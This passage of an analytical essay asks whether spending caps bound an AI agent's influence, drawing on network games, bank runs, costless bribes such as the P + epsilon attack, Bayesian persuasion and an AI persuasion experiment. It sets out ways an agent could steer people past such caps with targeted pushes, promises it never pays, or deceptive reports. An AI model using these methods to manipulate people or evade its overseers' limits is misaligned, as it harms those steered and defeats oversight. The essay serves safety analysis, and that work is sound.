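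The agent can raise everyone's order by pushing just one stallholder. At s = 0.10, a push of one crate raises her order by about 1.8 crates and each of the other nine by about 0.9, for a total of ten. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (2018) uses the term "keyness" for the effect that a push to one person has on the group's total. All ten stallholders have the same keyness here, but in most networks some people have far more than others.

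### The small-gain theorem

A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker creates the same kind of loop. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, has a result about such loops called the small-gain theorem, which Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara credit to George Zames in 1966. Lecture notes from Lund University define a component's gain much like environmental gain, with no signal as the baseline. By the theorem, a loop of two stable components that feed into each other is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

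Suppose the microphone and amplifier multiply a sound by 20, and 4 per cent of the loudspeaker's output returns to the microphone. The product is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. Feedback can then make the sound at most 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times, as large as it would otherwise be. This is the stallholders' fraction with 0.8 in place of 9s.

The theorem is attractive for safety work because it needs little information. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions without first assuming that a system was linear or stayed the same over time. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) state the result for any components with finite gains, as long as their outputs don't depend on future inputs and the loop's equations have a solution. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, extended the idea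 to components whose gain varies with the size of the signal. Their condition is roughly that a signal of any size must come back smaller after one trip around the loop. Similarly, an engineer who could guarantee that s never exceeds 0.10 in size would know that the ten stallholders' gain is at most 10, without knowing anything else about them.

The likeness goes no further than that guarantee, because the construction of an amplifier or a relay fixes its maximum gain, while the new footpath changes the stallholders' s, and the agent might change it too. The theorem assumes that the components' gains are fixed, so it doesn't apply if one of them changes. Failing its condition also doesn't prove that an environment is dangerous. Many amplifiers are stable with a loop gain far above 1 because their feedback opposes the signal.

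### Whom to push

An agent that can choose its targets will get more from the same budget. Galeotti and colleagues work out the best choice for a planner who can change people's incentives before they act. The planner's cost is the sum of the squares of these changes, and it can't exceed a budget C. Squared costs arise naturally if the planner pays people to change their minds, because those who are nearly indifferent need only a small payment and each further person needs a larger one.

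Their planner is benevolent and wants to maximise total welfare. But in two of their three main examples, welfare is proportional to the sum of the squared actions. If nobody has any push to begin with, the plan that does the most good therefore also causes the most change, and an agent with worse intentions could use the same mathematics.

Galeotti and colleagues split every possible plan into patterns that the network scales without changing their shape. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ and a multiplier, 1/(1 − sλ). The planner should favour the patterns with the largest multipliers, and if the budget is large enough, almost all of it should go to the pattern with the largest one. If we measure a push and its effect by the square root of the sum of their squared entries, that largest multiplier is the environmental gain g, and √C is the cap R.

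With complements, the best plan pushes everyone in the same direction and pushes hardest on people with strong links to other well-connected people. Suppose one central stall affects nine others and they affect it, but the nine don't affect one another. The best plan pushes the central stall three times as hard as each of the others. At s = 0.3, the network multiplies these pushes by ten.

With substitutes, people's reactions shrink a push that moves everyone the same way. Suppose a street has five stalls on the north side and five on the south, each stall competes with all five opposite, and s is −0.18. If the agent pushes all ten orders up by one crate, each stallholder cuts back because her rivals are ordering more, and every order ends up only 0.53 crates higher. But if it pushes each northern order up by one crate and each southern order down by one, the reactions reinforce each other.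 The northern stalls order more, so the southern stalls order less, which leads the northern stalls to order still more. Each northern order ends up ten crates higher and each southern order ten crates lower.

Both plans cost the same, because the square of a push is the same in either direction. An auditor who tried only the equal push would conclude that this street dampens whatever the agent does. An auditor who tried the unequal push but recorded only the street's total orders would see no change.

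How much the planner needs to know varies. If a network has two loosely connected communities, its two best patterns are almost equally good, and the planner needs a much larger budget before one simple plan is close to the best. Galeotti and colleagues also solve a version in which the planner knows only the distribution of people's initial incentives. If the cost is proportional to the size of the push instead of its square, the best plan spends the whole budget on one person. Many real caps on AI agents work this way, since a tenth message usually counts about as much toward the cap as the first.

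Most of these results assume that influence is mutual. Without that assumption, a small eigenvalue no longer implies a small gain. In a row of five stallholders, for example, each might add two crates for every crate added by the one before her and ignore the one after. Nothing feeds back, so every eigenvalue is zero and the ripples are certain to die out, but one extra crate at the start of the row still becomes 16 at the end. For networks like this, Galeotti and colleagues replace eigenvalues with singular values, which measure how far a matrix can stretch a column.

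### Bank runs

The network formula gives a finite gain as long as the ripples die out. When people choose between two actions, such as leaving their money in a bank or taking it out, there may be no finite gain. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, analyse the predicament of Anna and Ben for a large number of depositors. Each deposits 1. The bank invests the money, which becomes R next year but only returns the original 1 if the bank pulls it out early. Anyone who withdraws today is entitled to r, which is more than 1. If a share f of the depositors withdraw, each of those who wait gets

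R(1 − rf) / (1 − f),

or nothing if the bank has already run out.

Take R = 1.5 and r = 1.2, and let 20 per cent of depositors need their money today. If only they withdraw, everyone else gets 1.425 next year, which is better than 1.2 today. The two payments are equal when

f = (R − r) / (r(R − 1)) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

Depositors will wait if they expect fewer than half to withdraw, and will withdraw if they expect more than half to. So there is one equilibrium where 20 per cent withdraw and another where everybody tries to. In the second, the bank can pay only five out of every six depositors, and the rest get nothing.

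Now suppose that depositors expect 49 per cent to withdraw, and a rumour raises that to 51 per cent. Everyone then withdraws, instead of only 20 per cent, so a 2-point shift in expectations causes an 80-point shift in withdrawals, a ratio of 40. If expectations go from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent, the ratio is 400. The closer expectations already are to the threshold, the smaller the shift needed to cross it, so the ratio has no upper limit and no finite g exists, although the damage is still limited.

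Diamond and Dybvig do not model how expectations form. They point out that nearly anything everyone can see might set off a run, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots. They also show how a rule can remove the threshold. If the bank announces that it will stop paying out once 40 per cent have withdrawn, those who wait are sure of at least 1.3, so they have no reason to run and the bank never has to stop paying. But this works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will really need their money. If 45 per cent do, the bank will turn some of them away.

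### What a little uncertainty changes

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) argue that models with several equilibria unrealistically assume that everyone knows the facts exactly and knows that everyone else does. In their first example, from the economists Carlsson and van Damme, people decide whether to invest in a project. If a share l of them invest, each investor gets θ − 1 + l, where θ measures how good the project is, and everyone else gets 0. If everyone knows that θ is 0.6, there are two equilibria. Either everyone invests and gets 0.6, or nobody invests, because a lone investor would lose 0.4.

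Now suppose each person sees θ with a small, independent random error. However small the errors are, only one equilibrium remains, in which people invest if their estimate is above ½. Nobody with an estimate below 0 will invest, whatever the others do. People with estimates slightly above 0 realise that too few others will invest, so they stay out too. The same reasoning then applies to people with slightly higher estimates, up to ½. Similarly, people with estimates above 1 will invest whatever the others do, which leads people with slightly lower estimates to invest, down to ½. Someone whose estimate is exactly ½ expects half the others to have higher estimates and invest, so their expected payoff from investing is ½ − 1 + ½ = 0.

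This looks like good news for a resource cap, since a rumour can no longer switch people between two equilibria. But the single equilibrium may still be extremely sensitive. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the share who invest is

Φ((θ − ½) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, a subsidy that raises θ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the share of investors from 16 to 84 per cent. At the midpoint the gain is about 0.4/σ, which is 40 when σ is 0.01 and 400 when σ is 0.001. So the uncertainty does make the gain finite, but the better informed people are, the larger the gain becomes, and it has no limit.

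Public announcements have an effect of their own. Suppose everyone also hears a public forecast y of how good the project is, and the true θ varies around y with a standard deviation of τ. Morris and Shin combine the two kinds of uncertainty into one number,

γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²),

and prove that there is always a single equilibrium if γ is at most 2π. People then invest if their best estimate of θ is above a cutoff κ, which solves κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)). When y is ½, the cutoff is ½ too. If the forecast gets slightly worse, the cutoff rises by q/(1 − q) times as much, where q = √(γ/2π). That is 9 times as much when q is 0.9 and 99 times when q is 0.99. The denominator is the one from the stallholders' formula, with q in place of 9s, and the reason is similar. Each person becomes more cautious partly because the others have.

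The forecast can have this effect even if it contains almost no information. Morris and Shin let both kinds of information become more precise together, so that people give the forecast practically no weight when they judge the project. At γ = 4, a fall in the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 still raises the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.77. Each investor has learned almost nothing about θ, but she expects the others to be a little more pessimistic than she is.

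A modeller using these results would need to know a good deal about what each agent knows. Morris and Shin describe a currency crisis with one large trader among many small ones, where the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the rest. An AI agent that trades on a large scale could be in that position, and both its knowledge and its money would then affect the outcome.

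The evidence for the effect of publicity is fairly thin. Morris and Shin call the stories about markets overreacting to central bankers anecdotal. They also cite an indirect test by Michael Chwe, who looked at why Super Bowl advertising costs so much per viewer. The advertisers who paid extra for a large audience sold products that people prefer when others have them too, such as computers or beer, rather than products like batteries. This suggests that the price of publicity partly reflects its effect. If so, a cap on the agent's spending would give some protection, unless the agent can get publicity for free.

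### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, somebody broke into the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers, and posted "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. Washington time according to KQED, or 1:08 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*. Before the break-in, someone had sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving away their passwords, to the agency's network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The story never appeared on the agency's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*.

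The Dow Jones index of US shares immediately fell 143 points, or about 1 per cent, from 14,697 to 14,554. The broader S&P 500 index fell 0.93 per cent. Reuters calculated a loss of $136.5 billion by applying that percentage to the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion, according to International Business Times. The price of oil also fell, and traders moved money into US government bonds, according to the Associated Press (2013). The agency announced at 1:12 p.m. that the tweet was false. The Dow recovered fully within five minutes of the fall, although Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P's entire drop and recovery took about five seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. The Dow closed at 14,719, up 152 points for the day, UPI (2013) reported.

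The gain from this one message depends heavily on when we measure it. It was $136.5 billion per message a few minutes after the tweet and roughly zero by the close of trading, except for anyone who had sold at the bottom. The $136.5 billion figure also overstates the size of the event, because it applies the new price to every share in the index when only a small fraction of them changed hands.

The case is weaker evidence for a multiplier than it may seem. If traders believed that a bomb had gone off in the White House, a fall of 1 per cent could be their direct reaction to the news. If they doubted it but expected others to sell, the fall came from their reactions to one another. We can't tell from the size of the fall how much of it came from each.

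As with the forecasts from the weather service and the wholesaler, much of the effect depended on who seemed to have sent the message. The hackers used the reputation for accuracy that the Associated Press had built over more than a century. Hardly anyone would have sold a share because of the same words from an unknown account. The agency's correction, which did much to bring prices back up, was itself only a few short sentences.

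## Can an agent steer others with promises it never has to pay?

A promise can start a run on Anna and Ben's bank whatever each expects the other to do, whereas a rumour can start one only by changing those expectations. Suppose an outsider promises 11 to either customer who withdraws while the other waits. If Ben waits, Anna now gets 111 by withdrawing and 110 by waiting. If Ben withdraws, she still gets 60 by withdrawing and 20 by waiting. Withdrawing is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for Ben. Both therefore withdraw, taking out 120 in total, and the outsider owes nothing because neither withdrew alone.

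Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) analyse promises of this kind in general in *K-Implementation*. In their model, an outsider to a game can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players believe it will keep its word. It cannot change the rules, forbid any action, or make anyone pay or obey. The k in the title is the amount the outsider ends up paying.

The theory assumes only that players avoid dominated actions. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Players therefore don't need to predict each other's choices.

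### A fast service and a slow one

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's main example, two players, here called Carla and Dan, each choose between a fast service and a slow one, such as two communication lines. A player alone on the fast service gets 6, and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, it runs at half speed and each gets half as much. Carla's payoff comes first in the table.

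| | Dan uses fast | Dan uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Carla uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. In each, one player uses the fast service and the other uses the slow one. But the payoffs don't determine who should use which, so Carla and Dan may guess wrong and end up on the same service.

The outsider now promises Carla 10 if both use the fast service, and promises Dan 10 if both use the slow one.

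| | Dan uses fast | Dan uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla uses fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Carla uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Carla does better on the fast service whatever Dan does, because she gets 13 rather than 4, or 6 rather than 2. Dan does better on the slow service whatever Carla does, because he gets 4 rather than 3, or 12 rather than 6. So Carla takes the fast service and Dan takes the slow one. Neither promise comes due, and the outsider pays nothing.

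### The price of an outcome

Other outcomes cost money. Let z be the outcome that the outsider wants, zᵢ player i's part in it and z₋ᵢ everyone else's. Write Uᵢ for player i's payoff before any promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least the outsider has to pay is

k(z) = the sum over all players i of the largest value of Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ),

where xᵢ ranges over all of player i's actions. In words, the price is the most that each player could gain by deviating alone, added up over the players. The proof, for a game with finitely many actions and at least two for each player, has four steps.

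1. Drop any promise that rewards a player for something other than her part in z. It only makes the wrong action more attractive, so the remaining promises work at least as well without it.
2. Look at the case where everyone else plays their part. Player i's own part must be at least as good for her there as any other action, so the outsider has to promise her the most she could gain by deviating. This is the case that will actually occur, so the outsider will have to pay. The price therefore can't be lower than the formula.
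3. Look at the cases where somebody else departs from z. Promise player i enough to make her part the best action there too, with a little extra in at least one case to make it strictly better.
4. Every player's part is now dominant, so everyone plays it and the cases in step 3 never arise. Those promises cost nothing, however large they are, and the outsider pays only the amounts in step 2.

No term in the sum can be negative, because a player can always "deviate" to the action she already plays, which gains her zero. The price is therefore zero only when every term is zero, which happens exactly when z is an equilibrium. An outsider whom the players trust can steer them to any equilibrium of such a game, even the worst one, without paying anything.

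For Carla and Dan, the outcome where each uses a different service costs 0. If both use the fast service, each could gain 1 by moving to the slow one, so that outcome costs 2. If both use the slow service, each could gain 4 by moving to the fast one, so that outcome costs 8.

Now suppose the slow service gets worse, so that it gives 2.5 to a single user and 1.25 each to two. If both players use the fast service, each gets 3 and would get only 2.5 by switching, so the outsider can bring about this outcome without paying anything. If they use different services, the player on the slow one could gain 0.5 by switching to the fast one, so the outsider has to pay 0.5 to bring about that outcome.

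| Outcome | Price at first | Price after the slow service gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| One fast, one slow | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both fast | 2 | 0 |
| Both slow | 8 | 9.5 |

An outsider who could spend at most 0.25 could at first bring about the split but could not get both players onto the fast service. After a change in the players' payoffs alone, the outsider could get both onto the fast service but could no longer bring about the split.

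The same formula shows how much the government's guarantee raised the price of causing a run on the bank. Without the guarantee, a run is an equilibrium, so an outsider can cause one without paying anything. Once the government guarantees 110 to anyone who waits, each customer in a run could gain 50 by waiting instead, so the outsider would have to pay 100 in total. The government pays nothing as long as nobody runs.

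### Capping what an agent commits

In both examples, the outsider spends nothing, yet the players' behaviour changes. A resource cap assumes that an agent's effect is at most some finite multiple of its spending, which can't be true when the spending is zero and the effect is not. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, states the rule behind this for a model of advice: announcing a payment scheme is free, and a promise attached to an outcome that doesn't occur costs nothing, yet it can still affect what people do. For example, a shopkeeper who offers refunds on defective goods makes his recommendations more believable, even if all his goods are sound and he never pays a refund.

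The outsider must still be able to pay. Carla must expect at least 1 extra if both use the fast service, because she could otherwise get 4 on the slow one instead of 3. Dan must expect at least 4 extra if both use the slow service, because he could otherwise get 6 instead of 2. These two outcomes can't both happen, so the outsider could owe at most 4. A cap of 3 on commitments, meaning the largest sum the agent could owe in any outcome, would rule out this pair of promises, but a spending cap of zero would not. In the bank example, the outsider could owe at most 11, so its gain per unit committed is finite, at 120 / 11, or about 11.

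What an agent must promise also depends on how well the players reason about one another. If Dan can work out that Carla will choose the fast service, he will take the slow one without being promised anything. A promise to Carla of slightly more than 1 is then enough, and the cap of 3 would allow it.

A spending cap limits the size of each promise an agent can credibly make, as long as the cap is public and nobody else would cover the agent's promises. Players who know the agent has only five dollars won't believe a promise of ten. But the cap doesn't limit how many promises the agent makes, because a promise it never has to pay uses up none of its budget. The agent could back a four-dollar promise to one pair of players today and to another pair tomorrow, and after a thousand pairs it would still have its five dollars. It might also make many promises at once to people who don't know about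 each other. A cap on commitments would have to count every promise that is still open, and also limit how many the agent makes over time.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which the size of the promise decides the result. A woman and a man are driving towards each other. If she swerves and he goes straight, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If she goes straight and he swerves, she gets 2 and he gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −10 if they crash. She promises to pay him 20 if she swerves and he goes straight. That outcome would now leave her with −19, which is worse than crashing, so she does better by going straight whatever he does. He therefore has to swerve to avoid a crash. She gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while he gets 0 instead of 2.

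This works only if the promise is larger than 11. If she could promise at most 10, swerving would leave her with −9, which she would still prefer to a crash, so the outcome with payoffs of 1 and 2 before the promise is counted would remain an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues build a procedure around such a cap. In each round, every player may promise only a small amount, and another round takes place only if everyone agrees. They prove that, apart from some special cases, players can then use promises to reach the highest total payoff in a way that leaves everyone better off than before. They designed the procedure to make bargaining efficient, but the consent requirement also matters for restraining an AI agent, because without it the first driver could promise 10 twice, for a total above 11.

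### Players who learn by trial and error

Promises that never have to be paid work on players who recognise a dominated action, but many AI systems learn from repeated play instead. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the players have no regret in the long run, meaning that any shortfall between their average payoff and what the best single strategy would have earned shrinks to zero.

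Here a spending cap does help limit steering. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is always enough to steer such players permanently. In their proof, the players keep to the unwanted equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the promised payments. In any other round, they choose actions for which the promiser must pay more than half a unit, so a total budget of B can cover at most 2B such rounds.

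The protection weakens if the cap applies to average spending. The promiser can add a small bonus for playing the target, which makes it strictly better than the alternatives. In simple games, the average payment per round then shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 times as many rounds, the bound on the average payment falls to a tenth, while the bound on total spending rises a thousandfold. A limit on the largest single payment can be more effective. For any such limit, Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which players move in turn and a promiser who sees only the moves they actually make cannot steer them to the best equilibrium.

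### The P + epsilon bribe

The best-known costless bribe targets majority votes. Buterin describes it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack is on SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote on whether a statement is true and everyone who votes with the majority gets a reward P. A voter who expects the others to be honest can therefore expect to earn P by voting honestly too.

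Suppose there are 101 voters, the reward P is 10 and the statement is false. An attacker who wants the vote to come out "true" promises that if the majority votes "false", everyone who voted "true" will get 11, which is P plus a small amount ε. If the majority votes "true", the attacker pays nothing. The table shows one voter's payoff.

| | She votes "false" | She votes "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote "false"** | 10 | 11 |
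| **Most others vote "true"** | 0 | 10 |

Voting "true" pays more in both rows, so everybody votes "true", it wins, and the attacker owes nothing. Even voters who are certain that the attack will fail have the same incentive to join it, because the attacker has promised to pay them if it does.

In a comment on DanielVarga's LessWrong post *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015), a reader called Woett asked how a vote could be dominant if the game has more than one equilibrium. The table does leave out close votes. Suppose 51 people vote "true" and 50 vote "false". A "true" voter gets 10, and if she switched, "false" would win and she would still get 10. She therefore has no reason to switch, so the truth wins and the attacker has to pay 50 × 11, or 550. But this equilibrium relies on all 51 people continuing to vote "true" when they gain nothing by it, and if one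 of them switches, the other 50 get nothing. Buterin considers a similar plan, in which voters coordinate to let the truth win narrowly and collect the bribe, and expects individuals to abandon it. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) is more hopeful about a related attack on Ethereum, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Complying with that attack is never worse for a participant than refusing, but it isn't always better, so a coalition can refuse and defeat the attack.

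The attacker spends nothing but must be able to pay 550. Buterin discusses a remedy from Paul Sztorc that raises this figure. Each voter puts down a deposit, and the minority loses more of it the closer the vote is. The bribe must then exceed the deposit, so with deposits of 1,000 the attacker would need more than 50,000. Buterin also points out that Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory but has survived in practice, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic to make an attacker doubt the result.

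Political scientists had the idea earlier. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sway a committee without paying anything if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. Suppose each of three members would lose 10 if a proposal passed, and the outsider promises 11 to anyone whose "yes" decides the result. If the other two members split, a member gains 1 overall by voting "yes". If the other two vote the same way, her vote affects neither the result nor her payment. So all three vote "yes" and each loses 10, but the outsider pays nothing because no single vote was decisive.

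Spreading power among more people may not prevent bribery. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that a majority is cheaper to bribe when there are many small participants, because each has little effect on the result and bears little of the damage.

### Trust and observation

Monderer and Tennenholtz describe reliability as their outsider's only source of power. A new AI agent may have little of it, and the players have good reason to be suspicious. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) points out that a player who promises payments to others may profit by withdrawing them all and then breaking her side of the plan. Its remedy is a mediator whose offers are legally binding. A smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out automatically when certain conditions hold, can replace the mediator. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in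 *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built and tested contracts that let participants accept a bribe without trusting the briber. An agent with access to such a contract doesn't need a reputation, only money to lock up in it, and an operator could cap that money.

The outsider must also see what the players do, or it can't tell whom it owes. This is one reason voters are hard to bribe when ballots are secret. Players who choose at random are less of an obstacle, because the outsider can toss a coin itself, tell each player privately what to do, and promise a large payment to anyone who obeys when somebody else doesn't. A fair coin could then decide whether Carla or Dan gets the fast service, and the outsider would still pay nothing.

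Private information is a bigger problem. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player knows which of two games she is in and the outsider doesn't. The outsider wants her to choose U in the first game and D in the second, but it sees only her choice, so it has to promise the same amounts in both games, x for U and y for D. Against one of the other player's actions, U is worth 0 and D is worth 7 in the first game, so x must be at least y + 7. In the second game, U is worth 5 and D is worth 4, so y must be at least x + 1. No amounts meet both conditions, even though the desired outcome is an equilibrium. The outsider could still influence her by paying her enough to choose U in both games, but her private information prevents it from controlling her precisely.

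Promises also have to be paid when players make mistakes. If Carla and Dan each press the wrong button one time in a hundred, the smallest promises, of 1 and 4, cost about 0.05 per game on average. If the promises are larger, the players might also collude to collect them. With promises of 10, Carla and Dan could both use the fast service and share a total of 16, which is more than the 10 they get by using different services. With promises of 1 and 4, using the same service would bring them at most 8 in total, so they have no reason to collude.

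### Rival promises

Monderer and Tennenholtz leave open what happens when several outsiders want different outcomes. In the bank example, suppose one outsider promises 11 to a customer who withdraws alone, as before, and a second outsider, who wants to prevent a run, promises 41 to a customer who waits alone. Either promise alone would work for free. Together they make each customer want to do the opposite of what the other does. If Ben waits, Anna gets 111 by withdrawing and 110 by waiting, and if he withdraws, she gets 60 by withdrawing and 61 by waiting. In each equilibrium without random choices, one customer withdraws and the other waits, so both outsiders have to pay.

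Competition between promisers may therefore restore some of the protection that a spending cap was meant to give, but it doesn't reliably help the players. Geffner finds that when an adviser and the person she advises promise each other payments at the same time, they can end up with a lower total payoff than in any equilibrium without promises. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) study two parties that take turns bidding for votes with up-front payments and with promises that depend on who wins. In their model too, the winner and the amounts paid depend on what the parties and the voters want.

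### Finding the right promises

The price formula makes it easy to find promises for a single target outcome. Finding them is much harder if the outsider would accept any outcome from a set. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, prove that this problem is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero, so no known method solves every case quickly as the game grows. For each unwanted action, the outsider has to pick a wanted action to dominate it, and these choices interfere with one another. The problem stays hard if each player has only two actions and is affected by only three others. Chen and colleagues also report an error in Monderer and Tennenholtz's earlier proof of a similar result.

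NP-hardness is weak protection against a capable agent, because it concerns the worst cases and an agent can avoid the difficulty by settling on one outcome. The agent can also sometimes change the form of the promise. In Geffner's model, for example, finding an adviser's best single payment scheme is NP-hard even when the person she advises has only two actions, but a fast method exists if she may draw her scheme from a lottery.

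The difficulty may hinder the people who set the cap more than the agent. To show that an agent with no money to spend cannot force the players into any of a set of harmful outcomes, an auditor would have to know every player's payoffs and then solve the problem that Chen and colleagues proved hard.

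## How much can persuasion add to an agent's effect?

A promise changes what people stand to gain from an action. An agent with nothing to offer can still try to change what they believe, and Kamenica (2019) uses "persuasion" only for this kind of influence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much persuasion can achieve when the listener is perfectly rational and knows that the speaker is trying to manipulate her.

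In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which questions to ask an expert witness. He must report the result honestly, whatever it is.

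Take 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she knows that half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

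The judge loses nothing by convicting the people the investigation incriminates. Without the investigation, she would have got 70 verdicts right, all of them acquittals. She still gets 70 right with it, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. But the prosecutor can't get any more convictions than this. If his investigation incriminated 31 innocent people, only 30 of the 61 incriminated defendants would be guilty, or 49 per cent, and the judge would convict nobody.

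### Three judges, one piece of evidence

The 50 per cent threshold comes from the judge's goals. A judge who thinks it nine times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one will convict only at 90 per cent. For her, the prosecutor needs an investigation in which nine out of ten incriminated defendants are guilty. He can then add only 3.3 innocent people to the 30 guilty ones, which gives him about 33 convictions. In general, if the judge's threshold is t and is at least 0.3, the best he can achieve is a conviction rate of

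0.3 / t.

A judge who worries more about letting the guilty go free might convict at a 30 per cent probability of guilt. The formula gives a conviction rate of 100 per cent, but she would have convicted everybody without the prosecutor's persuasion, so it adds nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow work through only the judge who convicts at 50 per cent, and the other rows of this table follow from the same arithmetic.

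| Judge's threshold | Convictions with no investigation | With the investigation designed for the 50 per cent judge | With the best plan for this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 per cent | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The third column shows the effect of the same investigation, at the same cost, in each courtroom. It adds 60 convictions in one courtroom and none in another. In the last it removes 40, because a judge who would have convicted everyone learns that 40 defendants are innocent. This illustrates the first of the argument's three claims, that gain varies with the responders' goals, in a setting where nobody is confused or misinformed.

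A buyer's outside option works like the judge's threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a firm that lets consumers try a product before they decide. Suppose the product is worth between 0 and 1 to each consumer. Consumers expect 0.3 before trying it and can get 0.5 elsewhere. No honest trial can persuade more than 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of them to buy. If they can get 0.6 elsewhere, the maximum falls to 50 per cent.

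The prosecutor also does worse if he doesn't know which kind of judge he is facing. Suppose half the judges convict when guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, and the other half require 90 per cent. If he could tell them apart, he would average about 47 convictions in 100. If he can't, his best plan is to design every investigation for the stricter judges, and he gets 33.

### What a rational listener rules out

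The ceiling is 60 because a rational judge's belief after seeing the evidence, averaged over everything the evidence might show, must equal her belief beforehand. Here her belief in guilt is 50 per cent in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages 30 per cent. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50 per cent, so with an average of 30 per cent she can convict in at most 30/50, or 60 per cent, of the cases.

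Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor more than this, even if he could stay silent or lie to a judge who expects it. The ceiling therefore holds however many resources he uses, which a resource cap alone can't guarantee. But it depends on the judge's threshold and her initial belief, so anyone relying on it would need to know both.

Persuasion cannot change some listeners' actions on average. Suppose a politician sets a tax at the rate she believes is best, currently 30 per cent. An honest study might raise or lower her estimate, but the expected tax is still 30 per cent because her response is proportional to her belief. The prosecutor benefits only because the verdict switches from acquittal to conviction when belief in the defendant's guilt reaches a threshold.

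These results assume that the judge knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor reports what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the US Supreme Court, in *Brady v. Maryland*, obliges prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. If a prosecutor secretly broke this rule and reported an incriminating result for all 100 defendants, a judge who still trusted his reports would raise her belief in each defendant's guilt to 50 per cent and convict them all. Only 30 of her verdicts would be right. The judge with the 90 per cent threshold would also convict all 100 if she believed he had run the investigation designed for her, so deception removes both the ceiling on convictions and the difference between the two judges.

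If the judges know that he would report the same thing whatever he found, they learn nothing from the report and both acquit everyone. The effect is either 100 convictions or none, depending on what they believe about him. A judge who kept count would eventually notice that every result is incriminating, instead of 60 per cent of them. People can't keep such a count if an AI agent meets each of them only once or comes back under a new name.

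### How far AI conversations move opinions

Real listeners are neither perfectly rational nor endlessly gullible, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment. In the largest experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

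The average conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message from the same model did. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Several of their findings imply that a cap on the size of an agent's model would only loosely limit its persuasiveness. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of the training their developer gave them after the initial training. When the researchers had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies from a small open model at each turn, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, as much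 as a far larger commercial model achieved.

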